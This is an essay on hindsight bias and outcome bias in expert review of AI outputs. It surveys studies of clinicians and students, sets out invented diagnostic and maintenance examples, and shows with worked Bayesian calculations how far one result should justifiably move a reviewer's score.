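# Hindsight bias in expert review of AI outputs, and how to measure it with scores taken before and after context

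## What hindsight bias is and where it enters the review of AI outputs

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know a result to overestimate how foreseeable or likely it was beforehand. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, and Roese and Vohs (2012) report in *Hindsight Bias* that more than 800 scholarly papers deal with it, on subjects including medical diagnosis, auditing, labour disputes and sport. It can also arise whenever experts grade AI outputs, such as forecasts, diagnoses, research ideas or plans. If the expert already knows the outcome, the grade may reflect that knowledge as well as the work.

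### One diagnosis, scored twice

In an invented case, an AI system receives a chest X-ray and a page of notes on a patient with a cough and a fever. It reports an 85% probability of pneumonia and a 10% probability of a tumour, and recommends antibiotics and a CT scan the same week. A radiologist scores the report 8 out of 10. The scan leads to a biopsy, and the pathologist finds a tumour. The radiologist then rescores the same report as 5 out of 10.

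Her 8 is a pre-context score, because she recorded it before the news arrived, and her 5 is a post-context score. The score shift, the later score minus the earlier one, is −3. Several things could explain it. She may now believe that the tumour was easier to suspect from the X-ray than it really was. She may be marking the report down because the patient had cancer. The biopsy may have sent her back to the X-ray, where she noticed rib damage that she and the system had both missed, in which case the 5 is the better score. Or she may grade inconsistently, and would have given the report a 6 on a second reading even without the news. Change between two scores that the context did not cause is called drift. All of these could contribute to the same shift.

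### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias is an error in judging how likely an outcome was. It differs from outcome bias, which is rating a decision or a piece of work by how it turned out, beyond what the result reveals about its quality. Because a result sometimes does reveal something about quality, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, designed their study to exclude this possibility. They gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, together with the outcomes, and the students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had had. The outcome therefore added no evidence about how well the person had chosen, but the students still rated medical decisions higher when the patient did well.

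The original experiment on medical decisions had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it online with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition and chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Some participants read that it succeeded and others that it failed, and all of them rated the decision to operate on a seven-point scale. The two groups' ratings differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations (usually written *d*, where psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large). The gap was 0.64 standard deviations even among participants who said that outcomes should not affect the rating.

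A reviewer can have hindsight bias or outcome bias without the other. Suppose the radiologist correctly remembers that she would have put the probability of a tumour at about 10%, and still thinks that was right for that X-ray. She lowers the report's score from 8 to 5 because its leading diagnosis was pneumonia and the patient had cancer. She shows outcome bias but not hindsight bias, because her estimate of the probability hasn't changed. Now suppose instead that she has come to believe any competent reader should have put the probability at 40%, although she has found no overlooked sign. She leaves the score at 8 because she values the report's advice to get a CT scan, which was good at either probability. In this case she shows hindsight bias, but it can't be detected from her score.

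Baron and Hershey suggested that outcome bias works partly through hindsight bias, because a bad result comes to look foreseeable and the decision-maker then seems to have been careless. In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch tested how the two biases are related and reported that they independently affect how people evaluate a decision, which fits the separation in the radiologist's case.

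The two biases can move a score in opposite directions when an output turns out to be right. If the pathologist had ruled out a tumour, outcome bias would have raised the report's score, while hindsight bias might have lowered it, because pneumonia would now look like the diagnosis anyone would have made. Research ideas are more exposed to this because reviewers also grade novelty. In a 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff, people who learned the result of a study found it less surprising than people who considered the same result as only a possibility. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, reports an average effect of *d* = 0.40 in a later repetition with 608 participants. If a reviewer's score for a successful idea doesn't change, that is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer ignored the success, since the two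 biases may have offset each other.

### The three components of hindsight bias

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into memory distortion, inevitability and foreseeability, and treat them as levels stacked on one another.

Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier judgement, as when a radiologist recalls scoring a report 6 but the score sheet shows an 8. Inevitability is a belief about the world, that the event had to happen, for example that a shadow of that shape could only have been a tumour. Foreseeability is a belief about one's own knowledge and ability, that one knew it all along. Someone reviewing another's work can easily move from thinking "I would have seen it" to the accusation that "the system should have seen it".

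A written pre-context score reveals memory distortion, since anyone can compare it with the score the reviewer recalls. It does not detect the other two components. The radiologist can look at her own 8 on paper and still feel that the tumour was bound to be there and that she half suspected it. Roese and Vohs cite experiments from 2010 in which the three components varied separately, though they call the evidence sparse. They also expect influence to run mainly from the higher levels to the lower ones, so someone convinced that she knew what would happen will tend to think it was bound to happen, but someone who thinks it was bound to happen may not claim she foresaw it.

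An outcome seems more inevitable when people can explain it. They show more hindsight bias about events with a straightforward causal story, and a surprising result can also increase the bias if they find an explanation for it. By that reasoning, a biopsy result that comes with a tidy explanation of why the shadow looked as it did should distort the radiologist's judgement more than the word "tumour" alone.

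### Fischhoff's 1975 experiments

Fischhoff published the founding experiments in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of that paper, gives the full procedure. Participants read a passage of about 150 words on a little-known event. The best-known passage describes the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, without giving its outcome. The passage mentions that the Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000 but fought bravely on ground that suited their raids, that the older British commanders were used to war in the plains, and that the officers learned caution only after sharp reverses.

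Fischhoff randomly assigned the participants to five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four read it with a final sentence that presented one of four possible endings as true, a different ending for each group, so three groups received an ending that had not happened. All participants then estimated the probability of each ending in light of the passage, with the four estimates adding up to 100%. The table shows the mean estimates of the English-speaking participants, 20 per group.

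| Ending | Estimate by the group that read no ending | Estimate by the group that read this ending | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 23.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 17.1 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 15.7 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 14.7 |

Reading an ending led each group to rate it as more probable. The four estimates in the third column add up to about 171%, so the passage cannot support all of them. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times in all, using this passage, one about a near-riot in Atlanta and two about patients in psychotherapy. The estimate for the reported ending rose in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The rise for the British victory is the largest of the 24, so citing it alone overstates the typical effect.

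The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. Participants rated the relevance of each fact in the passage from 1 to 7. In a Hebrew-speaking sample, the caution that the officers learned late scored 5.78 among those who read that the British had won, 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who read no ending. If reviewers of AI outputs behave similarly, their written reasons offer limited protection against hindsight bias. Knowing the biopsy result may influence a comment such as "the report gave too little weight to the shape of the shadow" as much as it influences the score.

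These results don't show that people are unable to set the ending aside, because nobody had asked them to. In a second experiment, Fischhoff gave 80 students the same materials, each with an ending, and told them to "answer as you would have had you not known what happened". Their estimates for the reported ending were still higher than those of people who had read no ending, by an average of 9.2 points, which was not significantly different from the 10.8 points in the first experiment. The Gurkha passage was an exception. Students who read of a British victory and tried to ignore it gave that ending a 29.8% chance, against 29.4% in the group with no ending, and estimates for two of the other endings fell slightly. Fischhoff saw no reason for this apart from sampling error. The comparison groups came from the first experiment, which makes the comparison less reliable than if students had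 been randomly assigned afresh.

A third experiment comes closest to a reviewer's position. Ninety-four students guessed how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending overestimated how likely it had seemed to the others by 8.7 points on average. People who cannot reconstruct how things looked before they knew the outcome seem to have similar trouble judging how things looked to others who did not know it.

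In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) closely repeated the second experiment, in which participants were told to ignore the ending. They found an average effect of *d* = 0.60 among 890 participants, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. The same entry lists two failed replications, but both added a measure of depressive symptoms and they may well rest on the same data. In one of them, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 participants in Brazil and preregistered the study, meaning they fixed their plan before collecting data. They found no significant difference between people who knew the ending and people who did not, and only a small effect, *d* = 0.12, when they pooled all the comparisons.

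So the effect probably exists, but its size is unsettled. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall correlation of 0.17, roughly *d* = 0.35 if the groups are of equal size. They also suspected that "almanac" questions, on facts such as the distance between two cities, produce unusually large effects. In 2026, after a test found no support for the idea that preregistration protects researchers against hindsight bias, Hartmut Blank, of the Olympics study, and his colleagues concluded that "the generality of the hindsight bias phenomenon has been overestimated" (quoted by Rubin). These figures can't be used to correct the scores given by reviewers of a particular AI system, so how much a result sways those reviewers has to be measured directly. Most of the figures also come from students and online volunteers, and experiments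 on professionals provide separate evidence.

### What reviewers learn besides the output

Context is anything a reviewer receives beyond the output and its task. Outcome information is context that reveals what happened or what the right answer was, and only it can produce hindsight bias or outcome bias. The examples below are also invented.

| Kind of context | Example for the chest X-ray | Example for a research idea | Outcome information? |
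|---|---|---|---|
| Result | The biopsy report | The data from the experiment that the idea proposed | Yes |
| Reference answer | The diagnosis a panel of specialists agreed on | A published solution to the same problem | Yes |
| Author's identity | A label naming the AI system | A note that a doctoral student wrote it | No |
| Explanation | The system's reasoning, or a colleague's account of the missed tumour | The argument for the idea, or a post-mortem on the experiment | Only if its writer knew the result |
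| Other reviewers' scores | The marks of two other radiologists | The marks of a grant panel | Only if those reviewers knew the result |

Seeing the author's name can change a reviewer's score considerably, because reviewers may trust or distrust machines, but this shift is not hindsight bias and needs a different remedy. A reference answer gives reviewers outcome information even when it is wrong. If the panel misread the X-ray, the radiologist's judgement will shift towards the panel's mistake.

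Reviewers can also learn about outcomes indirectly. If a colleague who has seen the biopsy gives a low mark, a reviewer who sees that mark can infer part of the result. The choice of cases can also reveal outcomes, since an expert who receives forty diagnoses "from the complaints file" knows something about all forty before reading any of them.

### Ex ante quality and correctness

Whether the radiologist should ignore the biopsy depends on what she has to judge. Ex ante quality is how good an output was given only what was available when the system produced it. Aiyer and colleagues likewise expect an unbiased judge of a decision to consider only what was available when the decision was made. Roese and Vohs point out that the law in many countries also lets a court judge a defendant only on what he or she could reasonably have known at the time.

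We can roughly judge the bypass decision using only what was known before the operation. Without surgery, the man can expect to live ten more years. If the 92% who survive the operation can expect 15 more years, surgery offers an average of 0.92 × 15, or 13.8 years, as well as pain relief. By that measure, operating was a good decision even if the operation fails. Likewise, if the AI system's 10% estimate is right, about ten in every hundred such patients have a tumour, so one patient with a tumour does not refute it. A reviewer would need to compare many such reports with biopsy results to find out that the estimate should have been 20%.

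Reviewers judge ex ante quality when the result depended partly on luck, or when there is no result yet. A hospital may want to know whether the system reasons soundly from an X-ray. A laboratory has to choose among research ideas before anyone has run the experiments, and an inquiry into a failed plan has to decide whether the plan was reckless or unlucky. In other reviews, the question is whether the output was correct. Someone who measures a system's accuracy over a thousand diagnoses needs to check them against biopsies, and a reviewer who marks the pneumonia report "incorrect" after seeing the biopsy is not showing hindsight bias. An ex ante standard does not require anyone to forget the result. According to Roese and Vohs, knowing the result is useful when it guides present action and future plans, but can mislead when people use it to judge what someone should have known earlier. The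 hospital can treat the tumour and change how it uses the system without lowering the report's score of 8.

"Available" also needs a definition. The hospital archive may hold an older X-ray of the same patient, with a fainter shadow in the same place, that nobody gave to the system. The report may deserve its 8 if reviewers consider only what the system received. But if they consider everything the hospital had, the system and archive together deserve a lower score, and the fault lies with whoever decided what the system would see.

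Many score sheets don't specify which question the reviewer should answer. "Rate the quality of this diagnosis from 1 to 10" can refer to whether the diagnosis was reasonable given the evidence available at the time or whether it was correct. The radiologist may have answered the first question before the biopsy and the second after it. Her score would then have changed by three points because she was answering a different question, even though her opinion of the report was the same.

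## Evidence that knowing the result distorts expert judgement

If a score sheet asks only about ex ante quality, meaning how well the AI system used the information it had, the surest way to keep the result from affecting the score is to withhold it from the reviewer. By definition, a reviewer who already has that information cannot learn from a later result, such as a biopsy, how well the system used it. The rest of the argument needs evidence that knowing the result changes the score anyway, that this happens to experts as well as students, and that reviewers rarely notice it.

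### Identical decisions, different ratings

In one of Baron and Hershey's five experiments on outcome bias, 20 students each rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3 (clearly correct). A physician's decision to go ahead with a bypass operation averaged 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, students rated the decision 0.70 points higher on average when it succeeded. They gave both versions the same rating in 46% of pairs and rated the failure higher in 9%. But every student saw both versions, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which would have hidden some of the effect.

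A student might have suspected that the physician knew something the description left out. Baron and Hershey therefore had 40 students rate choices between simple gambles. They told the students that a fair roulette wheel decided the outcome and that the person choosing had no extra information. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated a choice 9.9 points higher on average when it won than when it lost. They also rated a choice 5 points higher when the gamble the person had turned down would have lost than when it would have won.

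In another experiment, which measured trust, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards. A red card would win the student and the classmate $20 each. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery" deck with an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching was sensible after a black card but the worse choice after a red one, which suggested that the mystery deck was rich in red. A classmate who lost both times had therefore chosen better than one who won both times.

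The students reacted the other way. Of the 29 who read that the classmate won, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the classmate lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. A hospital that decides after a handful of cases whether to keep using an AI system could make the same mistake.

People also misjudge their own impartiality. Baron and Hershey questioned eight of the 20 students afterwards. Seven said that outcomes should not count, and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher than failures, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

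In the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, each participant read only one ending, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. Participants rated the physician's decision to operate 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient had made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Ratings also varied much more after a failure, with a standard deviation of 1.55 for the physician's decision, compared with 0.84 after a success. Failure apparently had little effect on some raters but led others to judge the decision much more harshly. Only about one participant in six gave the outcome as a reason for the rating.

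The replication also makes it harder to call all of these ratings mistakes. Only 44 of the 705 people who completed the survey said that outcomes should not count, so most of the others were not breaking a standard they accepted. However, they answered after rating the decision, and some may have been defending the rating they had just given. The 44 did break their own standard, as the previous section reported, but the estimate is imprecise because the group is so small, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 1.08 standard deviations. For a reviewer, though, a personal view about outcomes matters less than the criteria on the score sheet.

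### Professionals judging professionals

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only the severity of the injury, so that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one became temporary. The anaesthetists, who did not know what the study was testing, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

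Changing the injury in a case from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points. Severity had a significant effect in 15 of the 21 pairs of cases. The cases covered eight recognised classes of anaesthetic complication, so the result does not come from a single kind of accident. All the reviewers knew that something had gone wrong, and the experiment did not include a comparison with unharmed patients, which might have shown a larger gap.

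A more recent experiment used scores, which makes it closer to the radiologist's case. For *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (2025), Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues recruited 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. The supervisors had been medical specialists for 19.5 years on average. Each read six invented cases in which a resident, a doctor in training, settled on one of two plausible diagnoses. In one case, the resident treats a breathless patient for pneumonia and never considers a blood clot in the lungs. In the final sentence, the patient either recovers on antibiotics or deteriorates because of the clot.

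Every supervisor saw three cases that ended well and three that ended badly. They gave residents an average grade of 6.26 out of 10 when the case ended well and 5.25 when it ended badly. The lowest passing grade in the Dutch system is 6, so the average grade was a pass after a good outcome and a fail after a bad one.

Van Sassen and colleagues also divided the supervisors' comments into separate points and counted 2.35 criticisms per case after a bad outcome, against 1.80 after a good one. The amount of praise hardly differed. About 97% of the points concerned the diagnostic process rather than the outcome. A resident reading the comments on a case that ended badly would therefore find criticisms of the reasoning, but couldn't tell from them that the same reasoning earned a pass when the patient recovered. Van Sassen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Laura Zwaan, a co-author,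 in which physicians identified twice as many errors in a diagnostic process when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

After writing their comments, the supervisors scored each resident again, and the gap in scores between good and bad endings was the same. The supervisors knew the ending both times, so neither score was a pre-context score. This suggests that having to give reasons does not by itself remove the influence of the outcome.

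The resident's reasoning was faulty in every case, because the resident never tested for the alternative. The experiment shows that the ending changed the score, but not which score was right. Perhaps 5.25 was fair and the good endings made the supervisors lenient. A group that read no ending would have helped to settle this.

In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024), 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners each read four short written cases, or vignettes, chosen to range from excellent to poor care. For each case, the researchers randomly told the physician that the patient had done well, that the patient had done badly, or nothing about the outcome. The physicians rated the care and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been. The table gives the results for three of the cases.

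| Case and intended quality of care | Outcome given | Physicians rating the care adequate | Average estimated probability of a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | None | 84% | 14.9% |
| | Bad | 44% | 32.4% |
| | Good | 88% | 20.0% |
| Trauma (below average) | None | 31% | 32.1% |
| | Bad | 9% | 43.5% |
| | Good | 43% | 31.5% |
| Chest pain (poor) | None | 8% | 49.2% |
| | Bad | 5% | 62.2% |
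| | Good | 24% | 38.2% |

In the abdominal pain case, a bad outcome roughly halved the share of physicians who found the care adequate. A good outcome changed little, but most physicians already approved of the care, so the figure had little room to rise. In the chest pain case, approval was already low and had little room to fall. The good outcome seems to have mattered more there, since three times as many physicians accepted poor care when the patient did well (24% against 8%). That comparison is less secure because the confidence intervals overlap slightly. If it holds, reviewers of AI outputs who know the result will reject some sound work because it ended badly and approve some careless work because it ended well.

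The fourth case, a patient with a headache who received excellent care, showed no effect on either measure. Plaum and colleagues suggest that outcome bias may be weaker when care is excellent. They also suggest a second explanation, that the bad outcome in this case was rare and every physician recognised this. Both explanations apply to this one case, so the data cannot separate them.

Peer reviewers also seem to respond to results. Aiyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which reviewers received manuscripts that were identical except for their findings. Reviewers were more likely to recommend publication when the findings were positive than when they were null. An expert who grades an AI system's research idea after someone has run the experiment is in a similar position.

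### Two routes from the result to the score

The physicians' estimates in the table show hindsight bias, and their ratings of care show that the outcome affected how they judged quality. Knowing the outcome could have lowered the ratings indirectly, by making a perforated appendix seem likely, or directly, without changing the physicians' probability estimates.

To isolate the direct route, Baron and Hershey told participants the probabilities, so that they did not have to estimate them. Ratings still followed the outcome. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczen, 2022) provides evidence for the indirect route. Across ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants, people who read about a harmful outcome thought the harm had been more probable than people who read about a neutral outcome did, and so judged the person responsible to be more negligent and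 more culpable.

Few reviews of AI outputs come with agreed probabilities. The radiologist has to judge for herself how suspicious the shadow was, so both hindsight bias and outcome bias can affect her review. Baron and Hershey expected that in real life the two biases could combine and distort an evaluation more than either would alone.

### Why the result has this effect

Baron and Hershey's main explanation is that people overuse a good rule. When little else is known about a decision, a bad outcome is some evidence that it was a poor one, and people learn this from experience. They then apply the rule where it no longer helps, as with the roulette wheel. Some participants also treated luck as a personal quality. One wrote that a good outcome showed that the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

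A second explanation is that the outcome draws reviewers' attention to some arguments more than others. After a patient dies in surgery, the risk of death, which was always an argument against operating, is the most prominent argument even to a reviewer who tries to reconsider the decision from the beginning. In Fischhoff's experiments, knowing the ending also changed which facts people thought relevant. Baron and Hershey tested the explanation by asking 41 students to rate the importance of arguments for and against each decision. For physicians' decisions to operate, students rated arguments in favour as more important after a success and arguments against as more important after a failure. For patients' own decisions, and for decisions about whether to run a test, the outcome had no significant effect on the importance of the arguments, although it still changed the ratings of the decisions.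 Baron and Hershey could not explain the difference and concluded that attention accounts for at most part of outcome bias.

People who know the result also build a story that leads to it. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, observed doctors doing this in focus groups. The doctors discussed a psychiatric case from a published homicide investigation. Halfway through, the researchers told each group one of three outcomes: the patient had killed someone, the patient had died by suicide, or nothing bad had happened.

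Doctors who were told of a homicide pointed to passages about the risk to others that they had paid less attention to before. Groups told that nothing bad had happened thought much better of the original management plan. The doctors built stories to explain whichever ending they were given, but they did not change the plan they themselves favoured. These findings are preliminary and come from ten participants, with no scores, so they illustrate the process but cannot measure it. They suggest that a reviewer's view of what she would have done may be more stable than her opinion of what somebody else did.

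Once reviewers have an explanation that connects the facts to the result, the case is easy to understand, and they may mistake that ease for evidence that the result was easy to predict. A radiologist who knows that a biopsy found a tumour sees at once how the shadow on the X-ray, the cough and the patient's weight loss fit together. She has no direct way to tell how much of that clarity comes from the X-ray and how much from the biopsy.

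An experiment on mammograms shows that knowing the result can distort perception itself. According to Medical Xpress' *Influence of visual hindsight bias in mammogram reading*, Hayden Schill and colleagues (2023) showed 34 expert radiologists series of abnormal mammograms at different levels of visual noise. The radiologists said whether each abnormality was a mass or a calcification, and how confident they were. Some series went gradually from blurred to clear, and others from clear to blurred. Radiologists were significantly better at identifying the abnormality in the noisiest version if they had already seen the clear one.

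Prior knowledge helped the participants to see, but to the viewer the improvement seems to come from the image alone. A radiologist who looks back at an old scan after a cancer diagnosis may honestly see a tumour that no radiologist could have found at the time. However, the participants did not judge anyone else's reading, and seeing a sharper image is different from reading a biopsy report. This effect could plausibly lead reviewers to score a colleague or an AI system unfairly, but the experiment did not test that.

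### How written reports carry the bias to later readers

Many reviewers learn about a case from a report by someone who already knew the result. That person chose which facts to include and how to connect them. If hindsight bias influenced those choices, the reviewer gets a biased account, even if the report never claims that the result was obvious.

Psychologists have looked for hindsight bias in Wikipedia by comparing versions of articles from before and after an event. They found no trace of it in most articles, but robust evidence of it in articles on disasters. Wikipedia's rules on sources may limit how much of their own bias writers introduce, but evidently do not always keep it out. An incident report on a failed AI system resembles the disaster articles more than the rest, because both are written to explain a harmful event that has already happened.

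Von der Beck, Nestler and colleagues note that, in earlier research, reading biased accounts such as Wikipedia articles increased people's hindsight bias. Readers who had never heard of the event developed the bias, and readers who already knew about it became more biased. Von der Beck and colleagues considered three possible explanations: the text repeats what readers already know, it arranges the information more coherently, or it adds facts that readers lacked. If coherence is responsible, a well-written post-mortem could influence reviewers more than a bare list of the same facts.

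A report may also lead its readers to guess the result. The dissertation *I knew it all along* describes two studies in which a plausible assumption about what had happened produced about as much hindsight bias as definite knowledge. Deleting the biopsy result from a report will therefore not help much if the radiologist can infer it from the rest.

### How large the effect is, and whether expertise helps

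The average effect in Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's review was small, roughly *d* = 0.35. The experiments on ratings of decisions give larger figures. Aiyer and colleagues found a gap of at least 0.77 standard deviations. For the Rotterdam supervisors, the average gap divided by the spread of the supervisors' individual gaps is about 0.8, calculated from the test statistic that van Sassen and colleagues report.

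These numbers do not show that doctors are more biased than students. The review dealt with hindsight bias, mostly in estimates of how likely something was, while the later experiments measured ratings of quality. The supervisors' figure also averages three cases per ending, which removes some of the inconsistency in individual scores and makes the effect look larger than it would for a single score. Both experiments used cases designed to be difficult to judge, and the headache case shows that the effect can disappear when a case is clearer.

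Experience does not seem to make reviewers immune, since the anaesthetists were practising specialists and the supervisors had long careers behind them. There is little evidence on whether experience reduces the effect. Plaum and colleagues report that years of clinical experience made no difference, in line with an earlier American experiment by Gupta and colleagues. But the regression Plaum and colleagues describe tests whether experienced physicians gave different ratings overall. Testing whether the outcome influenced them less would require comparing the size of its effect at different levels of experience. Aiyer and colleagues, however, cite a suggestion that seniority weakens outcome bias. An experiment that gave novices and experts the same cases, with and without outcomes, would be more informative than any of these.

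Some evidence from practising physicians also suggests that knowing the result has little effect on judgement. In a survey built around malpractice cases, community physicians said whether the patient should have been referred to a specialist. Changing the patient's outcome made very little difference to their answers, whereas changing the symptoms made a substantial one. The question may explain part of this, because it asked for a choice between two actions, while a general mark for quality leaves more to the reviewer's impression. The doctors in the focus groups also kept to their preferred course of action while their opinion of the case changed. If the type of question matters, the wording of a score sheet could affect how much the result distorts the score, although no experiment described here has compared the two kinds of question directly.

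### Whether written cases exaggerate the bias

Most of this evidence comes from vignettes, so it may not apply to real reviews. A vignette may be only a page long, with the outcome in the final sentence, where it is hard to miss. Researchers often choose an ambiguous case because a clear one would leave nothing to measure. The reviewers also know that no colleague's career depends on their answer. Van Sassen and colleagues acknowledge that static, invented cases leave out much of what happens when a supervisor talks to a resident, and that real diagnostic errors usually have several interacting causes.

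The objection applies only partly to the anaesthetists' cases, which were based on real patients. According to *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, a meeting report from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, Caplan and colleagues took all 21 cases from a study of closed claims. They invented only the alternative injury. The effect was large here too, although the reviewers read summaries rather than complete medical records.

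Real files might strengthen the bias. A patient's record can run to hundreds of pages, and a reviewer who knows the ending can nearly always find an entry that seems to foreshadow it. The logs of an AI system that worked on a task for several hours offer at least as much material. A long file also gives the reviewer more material for a causal story, and the result may appear in many places, including letters and later notes written by people who already knew it. This is inferred from the proposed mechanisms, though. An experiment would need to give reviewers both the full file and a summary of the same case, with different endings, to show whether the extra material increases or dilutes the effect.

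In vignette studies, researchers can assign good and bad endings at random, but hospitals tend to investigate the cases that went wrong. Plaum and colleagues point out that this selection lets poor care go unnoticed when the outcome is excellent. A company that reviews only its AI system's failures will likewise miss equally weak outputs that succeeded.

Real files also seldom contain everything the decision-maker knew, unlike the cases in Baron and Hershey's experiments. The surgeon may have noticed something that nobody wrote down, so a bad outcome can be legitimate evidence about what the surgeon saw and ignored. A lower rating after a death could therefore reflect reasonable inference as well as bias, and the experiments don't show how much comes from each.

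## The case that a known result should change the score

Scholars in law, psychology and philosophy have argued that a known result should often change a judgement, because it can be evidence of something the record leaves out. A reviewer who ignores a patient's death, for example, may discard the only evidence that the surgeon overlooked a warning sign nobody recorded.

### Bad results as evidence of bad decisions

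In *Hindsight Evidence*, Wittlin (2016) makes this argument for courts, starting with a police shooting. An officer approached a car after a robbery, the driver reached into his coat, and the officer shot and killed him. The officer described a quick movement, as if towards a weapon, but other witnesses disputed this. The driver was unarmed. The majority in *Sherrod v. Berry* held that his being unarmed was irrelevant because a jury should not know more than the officer knew when he fired. The dissenting judges thought it could help a jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. Used this way, the absence of a weapon is evidence about what the officer saw, and the jury would not be judging him by something he couldn't have known.

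Wittlin argues that bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do, so a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision. The strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome if the decision was bad divided by its probability if the decision was good. If the ratio is one, the outcome is irrelevant. She accepts that a single outcome cannot settle much and calls hindsight bias and outcome bias "real and troubling". She therefore thinks judges should weigh the value of the evidence against the danger that a jury will overreact to it, but that courts should admit it more often than they do.

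Baron and Hershey, whose experiments demonstrated outcome bias, later examined when judging by results is justified in *Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992). According to a reply by Lipshitz (1995), also called *Judgment by Outcomes*, they criticised research on the subject for failing to establish that such judgement is a bias. Lipshitz objected that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of the fallacy of affirming the consequent. An argument of that form would be that bad decisions usually end badly, this decision ended badly, and so it was probably bad. The conclusion does not follow, because good decisions may be so common that they account for most failures. But a failure can still raise the probability that a decision was bad, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the increase.

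### How far one result should move a score

Suppose an AI system analyses a factory's maintenance records and recommends replacing a pump to fix a recurring fault. An engineer reads a summary of the analysis and puts the probability that the analysis is sound at 0.70. She knows from experience that recommendations based on sound analyses fix the fault 80% of the time, and those based on unsound analyses 40% of the time. The factory replaces the pump and the fault returns.

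Out of 100 analyses like this one, 70 would be sound and 30 unsound. The repair would fail for 14 of the sound ones (20% of 70) and 18 of the unsound ones (60% of 30). Since 14 of these 32 failures would follow sound analyses, the engineer should lower her probability that the analysis was sound to 14/32, or about 0.44. If the repair had worked, she should have raised it to 56/68, or about 0.82.

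Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds. The engineer starts with odds of 7 to 3 that the analysis is sound. A failure is three times as likely after an unsound analysis as after a sound one, so the odds fall to 7 to 9.

If she lowers her probability to 0.20, she has lowered it too far. That figure would be justified only if failure were more than nine times as likely after an unsound analysis as after a sound one. If sound analyses fail 20% of the time, unsound ones would have to fail more than 180% of the time, which is impossible. The table shows the justified probability for different failure rates, starting from 0.70 in every row.

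| Link between soundness and success | Sound analyses that fail | Unsound analyses that fail | Justified probability after a failure | Justified probability after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound analyses never succeed | 20% | 100% | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| The engineer's case | 20% | 60% | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Mostly luck | 45% | 55% | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Pure chance | 50% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

To convert these probabilities into scores, suppose the engineer would give a sound analysis 8 out of 10 and an unsound one 3, and that when she is unsure she reports the average weighted by her probabilities. Her pre-context score is then 6.5. It should fall to about 5.2 after a failure or rise to about 7.1 after a success. If a failure leads her to lower her probability that the analysis is sound to 0.20, her score falls by 2.5 points to 4.0, and only about half of that drop is justified.

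The engineer's starting probability also matters. If she had begun at 0.90, the same failure would have left her at 0.75, and she should still have thought the analysis was probably sound. This is why the argument that Lipshitz criticised doesn't work as a proof, even though the failure counts as evidence.

Justified revisions also cancel out over a representative set of outputs, provided the initial probabilities were accurate. In the engineer's case, 32 falls of about 1.3 points balance 68 rises of about 0.6. If scores fall on average across such a set, justified revision can't be the only cause. But if a company sends its reviewers only the failures, even perfect reviewers will lower their scores on average. If the reviewers know from the start that they are reading failures, their first scores should already reflect this, and learning the details shouldn't lower those scores again.

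The calculation depends on failure rates that reviewers rarely know. A company could estimate them from earlier outputs that experts had judged without knowing the results. Without such records, the reasoning shows which way a score should move, but only roughly how far.

### Hedden's defence of hindsight bias

The engineer had read only a summary. In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that even a reviewer who had all the information the AI system had may have good reason to change her mind about how well the system used it once she learns the result.

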